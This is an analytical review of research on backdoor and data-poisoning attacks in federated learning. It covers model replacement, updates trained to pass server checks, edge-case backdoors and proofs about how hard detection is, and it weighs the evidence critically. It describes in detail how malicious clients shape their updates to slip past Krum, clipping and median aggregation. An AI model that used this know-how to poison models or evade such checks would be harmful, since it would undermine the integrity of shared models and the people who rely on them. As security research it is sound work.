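Bagdasaryan and colleagues had acknowledged that their backdoors would fade faster if honest clients had similar images. Their backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than the one for green cars, and they suspected this was because green cars were closer to what honest clients already had. The 2018 attack was therefore strongest when no other client had data that contradicted it. In the 2019 experiment, honest clients did have such data.

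This makes it hard to say how much of the success with a bound of 3 was due to the bound. The researchers did not repeat the test with the sevens removed from honest clients' data. Their assumption that honest clients have examples of the target seems fair for green cars, which many people photograph. But the attacker chooses the target and can look for one that honest clients are unlikely to have.

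### Training to pass the server's checks

Clipping is meant to counter attackers who need large updates. Two other papers from the same period describe attackers who train their updates to look ordinary. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls one of ten clients and takes part in every round. The clients' data is IID, which makes an odd update easier to spot. The model learns to recognise clothing in small greyscale images, and the attacker wants it to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker.

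The server in this study can check each update in two ways. It adds the update to the global model and tests whether accuracy drops well below what the other updates would give. It also compares the update's distances from the others with the distances among honest updates. An attacker who simply trained on the sandal and multiplied the update by ten succeeded within a few rounds, but failed the accuracy check every time.

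The stealthier attack minimises

loss = λ · L_target + L_clean + ρ‖u − ū‖

L_target is the error on the sandal with its false label, and L_clean is the error on the attacker's ordinary data. Minimizing L_clean keeps accuracy up. The last term keeps the update u close to ū, the other clients' average update from the round before. The attacker can work out ū by comparing successive global models and subtracting its own contribution. With this loss, the attacker's updates passed the accuracy check in 10 rounds out of 15.

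The best version alternates between the goals. The attacker takes a training step on the sandal, multiplies only that step by ten, and then takes ten steps on the other two terms. These updates passed in almost every round, and their distances from honest updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates. By the fourth round, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 88% confidence. Bhagoji and colleagues did not test clipping, but a bound that leaves honest updates unchanged would probably have little effect on updates this close to them.

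Robust aggregation did not reliably stop the attacks either. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server instead took the median of each weight separately, the plain attack reached its goal without scaling in 11 of 14 rounds. The stealthy alternating attack failed against this median, so an update that passes one check can still fail against a different aggregation rule.

The model can memorise a single sandal image without learning any general feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that the model forgets a backdoor trained this way so quickly that the attacker has to join every round. Data poisoning was even weaker. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's data had no effect on the global model.

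### Changes within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked robust aggregation more directly. They studied distributed training, in which all workers take part in every round and have the IID data that Krum's proof requires. The attacker controlled 12 of 51 workers, the most that Bulyan can tolerate. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

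The attacker first looks at what its own 12 workers would have sent if they were honest. From these it estimates, for each model weight j, the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ across all workers. It then trains a backdoored model with a penalty for straying from the mean, measured in units of σⱼ, and finally forces every weight into the range

μⱼ − zσⱼ to μⱼ + zσⱼ

All 12 workers submit the result. In the backdoor experiments, z was 0.2, so no weight was more than a fifth of a standard deviation from the estimated mean. Honest workers' weights are often further from the mean.

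This puts the malicious model nearer the centre than almost any honest one, so Krum tends to choose it, as it did in the 2018 experiments.

The trimmed mean failed for a related reason. For each weight, the version tested averages the 27 values nearest the median and discards the other 24. The 12 malicious values are close to the median, so the rule generally keeps them and discards honest values. The attacker's share of the average then rises from 12 in 51 to as much as 12 in 27.

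The backdoor trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image, meant to make the model choose the first class. Without an attack or a defence, the CIFAR-10 model had 59.6% accuracy.

| Server's rule | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
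| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Plain averaging resisted the attack best. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 7.3%, below the 10% baseline, so the attack achieved nothing there. But an attacker who expects plain averaging can use a stronger attack. With z raised to 1 and more weight on the backdoor, the success rate under averaging reached 100% on the digits.

The trigger here is a pixel pattern, so a backdoor can get past distance-based rules without natural inputs. The attacker needs to keep the update small enough and control enough workers to estimate how much honest updates vary. The reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, criticized its small datasets and single fixed set-up. One reviewer also asked whether the attacker's 12 workers really had no access to the honest workers' data.

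Small updates alone may not be enough to get past Krum. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, reports that medians and trimmed means failed against attackers who sent subtly poisoned updates over many rounds, while Krum held up well. Baruch and colleagues may have beaten Krum because they aimed their updates at the centre of the honest ones.

### Many small steps

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that any rule that ignores past rounds has this kind of weakness. Suppose honest values for a weight vary randomly by σ in each round, and the attacker always adds 0.2σ in the same direction. After T rounds, the random variation adds up to about σ√T, while the attacker's additions add up to 0.2σT. The attacker's total exceeds the random variation after 25 rounds, though no single round looks suspicious.

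Their remedy is to average each worker's updates over time before comparing workers, so that the noise in honest updates shrinks and an attacker's steady push stands out. This requires the same workers to return round after round, which phones rarely do. The proof also covers only attacks that limit the model's accuracy, not backdoors.

Clipping also doesn't depend on what happened in past rounds. If k of the m clients in a round are malicious and all clients have equal weight, the malicious ones can move the global model by at most kM/m in that round, where M is the clipping threshold, but the rule doesn't stop them from moving it the same way again in the next round. Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who could count on several rounds might find a better strategy.

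In a rough model of how these steps build up, the attacker adds c to the backdoor each round and honest training removes a fraction r of the total, which levels off at c/r. With a bound of 3 and one malicious client among 30, c is 0.1. The backdoor can then build up to 1 if honest clients undo a tenth of it each round, or to 10 if they undo a hundredth. The server controls c through the bound, but r depends on the honest clients' data.

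Lycklama and colleagues later compared attacks on common and rare inputs, with one malicious client in every round and their median-based bound on update size in place. The attack success rate stayed below 10% on ordinary sevens, as it had for green cars, but reached 50% after 75 rounds on a style of seven that honest clients seldom wrote. Wang and colleagues had based the attack in *Attack of the Tails*, their 2020 reply to the Google paper, on rare inputs of this kind.

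## 2020: backdoors on rare inputs

Sun and colleagues had let honest clients keep correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues chose inputs that hardly any honest client would have. They attacked models on five tasks and tested five defences. They also prove a theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples, but their evidence against existing defences comes mainly from the experiments.

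### What counts as rare

Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples D_edge a p-edge-case set if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in D_edge

P_X is the distribution of inputs, and p is small but greater than zero. The condition restricts only the inputs x, so the attacker can give them any label y.

Taken literally, the definition fails for continuous inputs, because any exact value has probability zero and so every input would satisfy the condition, however common. P_X therefore has to mean a probability density, which measures how concentrated inputs are around a point. Digital images are discrete, but they raise much the same problem, because any particular photograph of an ordinary plane is also extremely improbable. Density also has no natural scale, so a value of p is meaningful only relative to the densities of other inputs measured in the same way.

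To estimate density, the attacker runs ordinary examples through a trained classifier and records the activations z in its penultimate layer, just before the class scores. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture to these activations, a sum of bell-shaped clusters with as many clusters as there are classes:

p̂(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the weight of cluster c, μ_c is its centre and Σ_c describes its spread. An image whose activations are far from every centre gets a low density. With a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, digits from old Swedish church records got far lower densities than MNIST's own test images. An attacker can also use these densities to drop ordinary images from its training data.

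A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that almost any images from outside MNIST, including colour photographs, would probably score low too. The objection seems right, because the formula identifies unusual inputs but cannot distinguish an odd handwritten seven from a picture of a frog. An edge case also has to be a natural input for the task, and the researchers judged that by eye.

### The five targets

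The tasks use datasets from earlier work plus ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows the number of the attacker's mislabelled training examples.

| Task | Clients, total / per round | Inputs under attack | False label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 200 / 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck | 784 |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 / 30 | Sevens from Swedish church records | 1 | 66 |
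| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 / 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | a random class | 268 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 / 10 | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative | 200 |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 / 100 | Prompts about Athens | an unflattering word, such as "rude" | 100 |

Wang and colleagues found 245 photographs of Southwest planes through Google Images, shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels and kept 49 for testing. They added copies of each image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Three-quarters of the 196 test images therefore show a plane turned on its side or upside down. Few people would take such a photograph, so the attack success rate on this set may differ from the rate on ordinary photographs of Southwest planes.

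The attacks also began from models that had already learned much of the task. The digit classifier, for example, was 88% accurate at the start. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that backdoors last longer when the attacker waits until the model has reached this stage.

### Three ways to train the update

In the data-poisoning attack, the malicious client mixes edge-case examples with clean ones. The backdoor was weak when the mix had too few edge cases, and on CIFAR-10 it was also weak when the client used only edge cases. Training only on edge cases also produced an update with a larger norm. The researchers recommend that edge cases make up more than half of the data, though in their digit attack only 66 of the 166 examples were edge cases.

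The second attack uses projected gradient descent and is close to the norm-bounded attack that Sun and colleagues had designed. Whenever the client's model w′ is more than a distance δ from the global model w, the client pulls it back:

w′ ← w + δ (w′ − w) / ‖w′ − w‖

Pulling the model back once every ten training steps worked better than doing it at every step, perhaps because this left training more room to search in between.

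For the planes, δ was 2, which matched the server's clipping bound. The same radius failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. The researchers evaded these defences by starting with a smaller radius and shrinking it by 0.2% per round, which leaves a little over a third of the starting radius after 500 rounds. They tuned the radius separately for each task and kind of defence, so the attacker had to know roughly which defence the server used.

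The third attack adds model replacement. The client trains within a much smaller radius and then multiplies its update by n_S/n_i, the total number of examples in the round divided by its own. The radius was 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 test against clipping. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, the scaled update has a length of up to 1 and moves the global model by up to 0.1, while the unscaled attack with a radius of 2 moves it by up to 0.2. Scaling therefore doesn't let the attacker move the model any further once the server limits the length of updates.

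### Results against the defences

Wang and colleagues ran the main tests on the planes, digits and tweets, with one malicious client in every tenth round. On the image task, the data-poisoning attack failed against both Krum and Multi-Krum because ordinary training on the poisoned data made the update large enough for both rules to reject it. On the tweets, the same attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Norm clipping and the geometric median only slowed the attack, because the attacker could add a little of the backdoor each time it took part.

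The attacks with projection evaded all of these rules. Krum selected the norm-constrained update, as it had selected a similar one in the 2018 experiments, and strengthened the attack by discarding the honest updates.

Choosing a rare target did not by itself hide the attacker's update from distance-based rules. The attacker also had to limit the update's length. But the choice of target probably mattered a lot against clipping. Sun and colleagues had stopped an attack on ordinary sevens with a bound of 3, even though the attacker joined every round. Wang and colleagues used a tighter bound of 2 on the same dataset with the same number of clients, and the attack on the Swedish sevens still worked, even though the attacker joined only one round in ten. The comparison is imperfect because the typical length of honest updates may have differed between the two experiments.

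The paper lists weak noise among the defences its attacks can survive. In a separate test with the planes, however, enough noise kept the backdoor out but also lowered accuracy on the main task.

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) gives figures for the norm-constrained edge-case attack on the same two image datasets.

| Server's rule | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Main accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits |
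|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.1% | 87.1% | 96% |
| Geometric median | 65.3% | 86.5% | 97% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 81.2% | 12% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 87.4% | 84% |
| Clipping with weak noise | 53.1% | 73.8% | 89% |

None of the four defences made much difference on CIFAR-10, though Krum blocked the norm-constrained attack on the digits. The CIFAR-10 success rates all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 196, the size of the original Southwest test set, so they probably rest on the same 49 photographs and their rotations. That is too few to tell whether Krum, at 59%, really did better than the geometric median, at 65%.

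### Compared with other backdoors

The reviewer who questioned the definition also asked for a comparison with pixel triggers. The published paper doesn't include one, so its results cannot show that edge-case backdoors are harder to detect than pixel-trigger ones.

*Defending the Edge* (2025) compares the edge-case attack with BadNets, an early pixel-trigger attack, on CIFAR-10. With no defence, BadNets reached 94.4% success and the edge-case attack reached 89.8%. Under Multi-Krum, the rates were 88.4% and 84.3%. Under each of the four other defences tested, the two attacks were within five percentage points of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. The clients had IID data, which favours the server. These results give no sign that rare inputs have a general advantage over a pixel pattern, but they measure how well each backdoor worked, not how many malicious updates the server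 caught.

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) found that a backdoor on rare inputs succeeded more often than one on common inputs. It compared Southwest planes labelled as trucks with dogs labelled as trucks. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious and kept their updates close to the expected size of honest ones. The Southwest backdoor reached at least 98% success under clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. The dog backdoor reached 97% under clipping and 94% under Krum, but only 81% under Multi-Krum.

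The difference was much larger after the attack had ended. With Multi-Krum, the model still labelled 94% of Southwest planes as trucks 600 rounds later, but only 8% of dogs. Many honest clients had images of dogs with correct labels, but none had images of Southwest planes.

### When honest clients have the correct labels

Wang and colleagues tested this effect by giving some of the edge-case examples, with their correct labels, to honest clients. In one version, the attacker kept half the examples and about 2% of honest clients split the rest. In another, the attacker kept a tenth and about 5% of honest clients split the rest. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients received more of the examples, but it remained fairly strong when they held half.

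The same reviewer found this surprising, since half of the labels were correct and half were wrong. The number of times each client took part may explain some of it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, four honest clients out of 200 (2%) had Southwest planes. Each would be selected about once in 20 rounds, so together they would appear about twice in ten rounds. Each had an eighth of the Southwest examples, so two appearances would contribute a quarter of them. The attacker, who had half of the examples, took part once in those ten rounds. The model was therefore trained on about twice as many wrong labels as correct ones.

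When honest clients hold 90% of the examples, they outweigh the attacker instead. Ten honest clients with 9% of the set each would appear about five times in total over ten rounds, contributing about 45% of the set against the attacker's 10%.

However, the experiment changes two things at once. As honest clients gain correctly labelled examples, the attacker loses mislabelled ones. Wang and colleagues had found that the backdoor is weak when the attacker has too few edge-case examples, so some of the decline may come from the attacker's smaller training set. A cleaner test would have added new examples to the honest clients' data without changing the attacker's.

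Lycklama and colleagues provide separate evidence that backdoors on rare inputs last longer. When they attacked in a single round without a norm bound, a backdoor on rare sevens survived for at least 200 rounds, while one on ordinary sevens almost disappeared within a few. They also trained a model to give the attacker's label to images of random noise, an extreme case of inputs no honest client has, and it kept doing so for many rounds. With a norm bound, the attack on rare inputs failed if the attacker had only one round. An attacker present in every round could still insert the Southwest backdoor, but needed 500 rounds to reach 50% success.

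In some models, a backdoor can fade quickly even if its trigger is rare. Neves repeated the Athens attack on a word predictor, with a malicious client in every round and no defence. The backdoor reached 100% success, but fell to 39% within 100 rounds of the attack's end and to zero within 300. Even if the prompt was rare, honest training apparently changed the weights the backdoor relied on.

### How often the attacker takes part, and the size of the model

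On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied how often a malicious client joined, from every round to one round in 100. In other tests, the attacker controlled a fixed share of clients, from 0.5% to 5%, which joined only when the server selected them. With 200 clients, 0.5% is a single client, which the server would select for about one round in 20. The attack was slower when malicious clients joined less often, but the researchers report that even a client that rarely joined could gradually insert the backdoor if training went on long enough.

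This result fits a rough model in which the backdoor's strength levels off at c/r, where c is what the attacker adds per round and r is the fraction that honest training removes per round. An attacker who joins one round in 100 has a very small average c, so the attack can succeed only if r is even smaller. That is plausible when no honest client has images of Southwest planes, but the result may not hold if a few honest clients have images of the target.

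Wang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. They saw this when they halved and doubled the width of their image classifier's layers, and again when they varied the size of the word vectors and hidden layers in their tweet classifier from 25 to 200. The attack on the tweet classifier worked easily at sizes of 100 and above and became harder below that. A model with spare capacity can memorise exceptions without disturbing what it has learned about other inputs. Shrinking the model makes the attack harder, but smaller models were also less accurate on their main task.

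### The honest clients that Krum rejects

A client with unusual data can look suspicious even if all its labels are correct. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients, who correctly labelled their share as planes. Krum never selected an update from these ten clients. Multi-Krum rejects only a few updates at a time, so it sometimes accepted theirs, mainly when several of them were in the same round.

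Krum picks one update per round, so it rarely picks most clients. But if this run lasted 500 rounds, like most of the other experiments, random selection would have picked the ten clients about 25 times in total, whereas Krum never picked them. Krum blocked the data-poisoning attack, but it also kept the model from learning from the clients that could have corrected it.

In a second experiment, which measured the effect on accuracy, the researchers split CIFAR-10 evenly among 91 honest clients and gave one of them 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW Airlines, an Icelandic carrier. All the honest clients took part in every round, along with an attacker who used data poisoning for 50 rounds. Krum excluded both the attacker and the client with the WOW planes. It kept the attack success rate low, but the resulting model could not classify the WOW planes correctly.

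To compare clients, the researchers divided the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, so a ratio of 1 would mean the model was equally accurate for every client. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defence, but without a defence the attackers succeeded in inserting the backdoor.

This second experiment is weaker evidence that Krum penalises unusual data. Krum could select at most 50 of the 91 honest clients over 50 rounds, so it had to leave out at least 41 regardless of their data. The extra photographs also roughly doubled the WOW client's data, since an even split gives each client about 550 images. Wang and colleagues had found that clients with more data send longer updates, so Krum may have rejected this client partly because it held more data. A control client with 588 extra ordinary images would have helped to separate the two explanations.

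Adding noise had a similar drawback. As the researchers added more, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further than overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found a similar pattern in word prediction. Edge-case backdoors also target small groups, such as people with an uncommon handwriting style, so both the attack and some of the defences can make a model worse for them.

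### In or out of distribution

Researchers disagree about whether edge cases belong to the data distribution. Wang and colleagues write that their examples come from "in-distribution data" but are absent from the original datasets. Yet they named their code repository "OOD_Federated_Learning", where OOD stands for "out of distribution". In *FedGrad* (2023), Nguyen, Wong and colleagues describe edge cases as "far from the global distribution".

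The disagreement is partly about which distribution P_X describes. Southwest planes are ordinary among all planes, but they have probability zero in the simulated honest clients' data. The formula P_X(x) ≤ p admits such inputs, but Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 in a remark, which suggests that they meant inputs that are rare rather than absent. The Southwest planes fit that intention only if P_X describes a wider population than the clients in the experiment.

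Wang and colleagues justify the exclusion by citing earlier work that found truly out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect than rare ones. That work was about recognising odd images given to a finished model. It doesn't follow that training on such images makes a client's update easier for a server to recognise.

Neves classifies backdoors by whether honest clients have data like the backdoor inputs. A backdoor on dogs is in-distribution if honest clients have images of dogs. A backdoor on Southwest planes is an edge case because honest clients have images of planes, but few or none from that airline. To create an out-of-distribution backdoor, Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data and had the attacker label dogs as cats. However, a model that has never learned the class "dog" will likely label many dogs as cats even without an attack. In several tests of this kind, the success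 rate was already above 60% when the attack began, so the attack may not have caused much of the final rate.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) argue in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* that edge cases lie within the main task's distribution, so a model that generalises well may still classify them correctly. Their attack uses inputs unrelated to the task, such as handwritten digits given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. When malicious clients simply trained on the digits, their updates differed so much from honest ones that Multi-Krum detected them effectively, as it had detected data poisoning with the Southwest planes.

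## Why a backdoor on rare inputs leaves little trace

Alongside their experiments, Wang and colleagues present a theorem and two propositions on why backdoors are easy to insert and hard to find. None of the three involves clients, rounds or averaging, but the theorem is still relevant to federated learning because it estimates how far an attacker has to move a model's weights, and a server can measure that distance. The propositions are about searching a finished model for a backdoor.

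### A model with two features

Suppose a model computes a score from two features of an image and labels the image a plane if the score is positive and a truck if it is negative. The weights are (1, 0.2), and an ordinary plane has the features (1, 0), so its score is 1. The attacker wants another image to score −0.2 without changing the ordinary plane's score. Changing the first weight would change that score, so the attacker can change only the second.

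| Image under attack | Features | Score before | Change needed in score | Length of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare image | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary plane with a patch | (1, 0.3) | 1.06 | −1.26 | 4.2 |
| Nearly ordinary plane | (0.99, 0.14) | 1.018 | −1.218 | 8.7 |

The length of the weight change is the needed change in score divided by the size of the image's second feature, the only part of the image that the ordinary plane lacks. The rare image needs only a short weight change because its second feature is large and its score was already close to zero. The patched plane needs a weight change about ten times as long because it still has all the features that made the original look like a plane.

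These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real network, but they suggest that being rare is not enough for an input to leave little trace. A semantic trigger on a common class, such as green paint on a car, resembles one of the last two rows, because a green car shares most of its features with other cars. A Southwest plane has the same wings and tail as any other plane, so it may also be closer to the patched plane than to the rare image.

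### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 extends this calculation to one layer of a neural network. The layer multiplies the numbers that enter it, called activations, by a matrix of weights, W. The attacker starts with an adversarial example for each edge-case input, made by a small edit, of length less than ε, that causes the clean model to give the attacker's label. To avoid editing the input at test time, the attacker changes W so that the layer's output for the unedited input matches its old output for the edited one. The later layers stay the same, so the model gives the unedited input the attacker's label.

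If Δ is the change to W, it has to satisfy

Δb = 0 for the activations b of every benign input

Δa = We for the activations a of every edge-case input

Here e is the amount by which the edit would have shifted a. Wang and colleagues put the activations of all the inputs into the rows of a matrix A. A second matrix, E, has one column per input, containing e for edge cases and zeros for benign inputs. The two conditions then become ΔAᵀ = WE. When this has many solutions, the shortest is

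Δ = WE(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

If no layer's weights can make a vector longer, the length of this solution has an upper and a lower bound:

‖We‖ / ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√k / ρ

The number of edge-case inputs is k, and the smallest singular value of A is ρ. This value is close to zero when one input's activations are almost a weighted sum of the others'. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the weight change has length at most 0.2 for one edge-case input and at most 2 for 100.

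The lower bound follows from subtracting the two conditions, which gives Δ(a − b) = We. If an edge-case input has nearly the same activations as a benign one, Δ must be large to turn that small difference into a shift that changes the label. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to choose edge cases.

Both published versions of the theorem misstate the lower bound by using the layer's whole output for the edited input instead of the shift We. If the model already gave the attacker's label, no weight change would be needed, but the printed bound would still be positive. The proof in the appendix derives the version given here.

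Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, this is true for a defender who wants to guarantee that no small weight change creates a backdoor. A federated server can have a weaker goal, such as slowing the attacker enough for honest training to undo the attack. The upper bound is also not specific to rare inputs, since ordinary images have adversarial examples too. The argument that a backdoor on rare inputs leaves little trace depends on how far their activations are from those of benign inputs.

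### How many inputs fit in a layer

The formula for Δ requires AAᵀ to be invertible, so the activation vectors of all the inputs must be linearly independent. If a layer receives d activations per input, at most d inputs can meet this condition. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier receives 512 activations per input, and the attacker had 784 images of Southwest planes. The theorem therefore cannot cover all of these images at that layer, even with no benign inputs.

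A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper similarly objected that activations in real networks are highly correlated, so A probably doesn't have full rank and the upper bound may be vacuous.

This objection applies to the formula but not necessarily to the attack. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to a layer without assuming independence. An exact solution exists if the shifts the attacker wants obey the same linear relations as the activations. The attacker wants zero shift on every benign input, which satisfies those relations however correlated the benign activations are. For a single edge-case input, an exact solution then requires only that part of its activation vector lie outside the space spanned by the benign activations. The larger that part is, the smaller the weight change, as in the two-feature example.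 Correlation among benign activations can help the attacker by leaving more directions free.

But if the benign activations span the whole space, the condition Δb = 0 allows no change. This could easily happen with 50,000 training images and a layer that receives 512 activations. The attacker then has to accept small changes in the model's response to benign images, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

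The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the shortest change. Evans and Tanner tested this on a five-layer network and artificial data, retraining one layer at a time to change the label of a single point. The theoretical minimum was between 0.10 and 0.42, depending on the layer. With a weak penalty on the length of the change, training changed the label but moved the weights 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as necessary. With a stronger penalty, the change was within 7% of the minimum in the last two layers, but training failed to change the label in the other three. In a separate test on a ten-layer network, the change became shorter when they spread it over more layers, so an attacker may need a shorter change than the minimum for one layer.

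In the federated experiments, Wang and colleagues' attacker got past Krum only by limiting the length of its updates, which is further evidence that keeping an update short takes deliberate effort.

### Directions that clean data leave unused

An attacker who can tolerate small changes on clean data has more options. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, start from a trained clean model and estimate the weight change that adds a backdoor as

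δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g

The gradient g points in the direction in which the error on backdoor examples rises fastest, and η is the ratio of backdoor examples to clean ones. The Hessian matrix H measures how quickly the error on clean data grows as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse favours directions in which the weights can move far with little effect on that error.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that δ is small if the backdoor pattern is strong and uses features that vary little in the clean data. Their examples are a blank corner of an image and a rare word. The 2018 word-prediction backdoors fit this result, since a rarer trigger word halved the length of the update.

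A pixel-trigger backdoor can also barely change a model's accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues added one to a trained classifier using only 640 CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor succeeded 97.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 93.6%.

In the two-feature example, making the patch ten times as strong changes the image's features to (1, 3) and reduces the weight change from 4.2 to 0.6. At (1, 6), the weight change is 0.4, the same as for the rare image. The rare image therefore needs a much smaller weight change than the patched one only if the patch is weak.

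In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a different group, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), studied which trigger patterns are most effective. For a pattern of fixed strength, the best direction is the one in which clean data become scarce fastest. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, this is the direction with the least variance. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily faint pattern in that direction works. On CIFAR-10, they found that three subtler attacks changed low-variance directions more than a plain corner patch did.

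Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove that the lowest-variance direction is also the most damaging one for linear models trained with squared error. They saw the same result in tests with ResNet-18, a common image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also find that a stronger trigger in training can make the attack less effective if the trigger at test time has a fixed strength. The model needs very little weight to recognise a strong trigger, so a weaker one at test time has too little effect. In the two-feature example, an attacker who trains on (1, 6) needs a weight change of only 0.4, but a plane with the original weak patch, (1, 0.3), would score 0.94, and the model would still label it a plane.

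An attacker with a pixel trigger may therefore have to choose between a small weight change and an inconspicuous pattern. An attacker who uses unedited natural inputs avoids this choice, but can't strengthen the inputs' features and so has to find ones that are already distinctive enough. These analyses don't measure updates from federated clients, so they can't show which kind of backdoor produces the smallest updates. They do show that small weight changes are not unique to backdoors on rare natural inputs.

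### Proposition 1: checking every input

In Proposition 1, a defender has the finished model f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input, with all input values between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether f and g differ on at least one input is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

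The proof converts a logic problem called 3-SAT into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. For m clauses, Wang and colleagues build the network

f(x) = max(0, c₁(x) + … + cₘ(x) − m + 1)

Each cᵢ equals 1 when a true-or-false input satisfies clause i and 0 otherwise. If such an input satisfies every clause, the sum is m and f is 1; otherwise f is 0. The paper also shows that values between true and false cannot make f positive unless some true-or-false input does too. So if g is zero everywhere, checking whether f ever differs from g solves the logic problem.

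NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some networks are hard to check, and these may be very different from the ones federated training produces. The proposition also counts every mistake as a backdoor, so an ordinary image classifier with 78% accuracy would have thousands of them. A defender who had the correct answer for every input wouldn't need the model. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the backdoor's inputs are rare.

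### Proposition 2: a region too small to find

Proposition 2 is about rare inputs. It claims that two functions can differ only in a region so small that searching with gradients will almost certainly miss it. The proof in the longer version of the paper uses inputs with n values, whose average is m(x), and the functions

f(x) = max(0, m(x) − 1)

g(x) = max(0, m(x) − 1/2)

No average can exceed 1, so f is always zero. The two functions differ where the average is above 1/2. When the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this region has probability one half, because the average is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. The appendix incorrectly gives the probability as at most e^(−n/2). The NeurIPS version by Wang and colleagues leaves out the proof sketch and describes the region as "vanishingly small", but the main text gives no corrected threshold.

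Raising the threshold in g from 1/2 to 3/4 fixes the construction. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives a probability of at most e^(−n/8). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this bound is e^(−384). The two functions still differ by 1/4 when every value is 1.

But a small region is not enough to defeat a gradient search. The search fails on the outputs of f and g because both are exactly zero outside the region, so their gradients don't show where the region is. A real classifier's scores usually vary with the input. Even in this example, anyone who can look inside g can follow the gradient of m(x) − 3/4 before the maximum sets it to zero. That gradient leads towards the hidden region from any starting point.

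Another problem is that the uniform distribution gives every input the same density, so no input is rarer than any other by Wang and colleagues' definition of an edge case. Almost every image drawn from this distribution would look like static, and a photograph of a cat would be as improbable as one of a Southwest plane. Reviewers questioned both the uniform assumption and whether the edge cases in the experiments really had such tiny probabilities.

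A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without first finding an input that triggers it. *CLIBE* (2024) tests whether a small change to a text model's weights makes it favour one label. Its theoretical analysis, on simplified data, shows that such a change exists for a backdoored model but not for a clean one. However, the method is designed for triggers that vary from text to text, so this result is not evidence that it would find a backdoor limited to a few unusual planes.

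### Stronger limits on detection

Cryptography provides stronger evidence that some backdoors are undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) shows how to plant backdoors in certain simple models so that no efficient test can detect them, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Unlike Proposition 1, the result applies to the models this method produces, not just to a few worst cases. However, the attacker in the paper controls the random choices made throughout training, and a single federated client does not.

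*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that edits the weights of an existing network and hides the edits with random noise. The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy that has only the noise. A federated server would instead compare the attacker's update with updates from honest training, so the guarantee of undetectability may not carry over. The trigger is a signal in a secret direction that clean inputs don't normally follow. This strong theoretical guarantee therefore applies to a crafted trigger, even though edge-case backdoors have the reputation for being harder to detect.

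Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about the attack, except when the set of possible inputs is very small. This may put pixel triggers at a disadvantage, because a defender can assume that the trigger is a small pattern that makes the model give many images the same label, and then search for it. Some defences recover such patterns from the model. It is much harder to search for an unspecified rare natural input.

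### Four reasons a backdoor can escape notice

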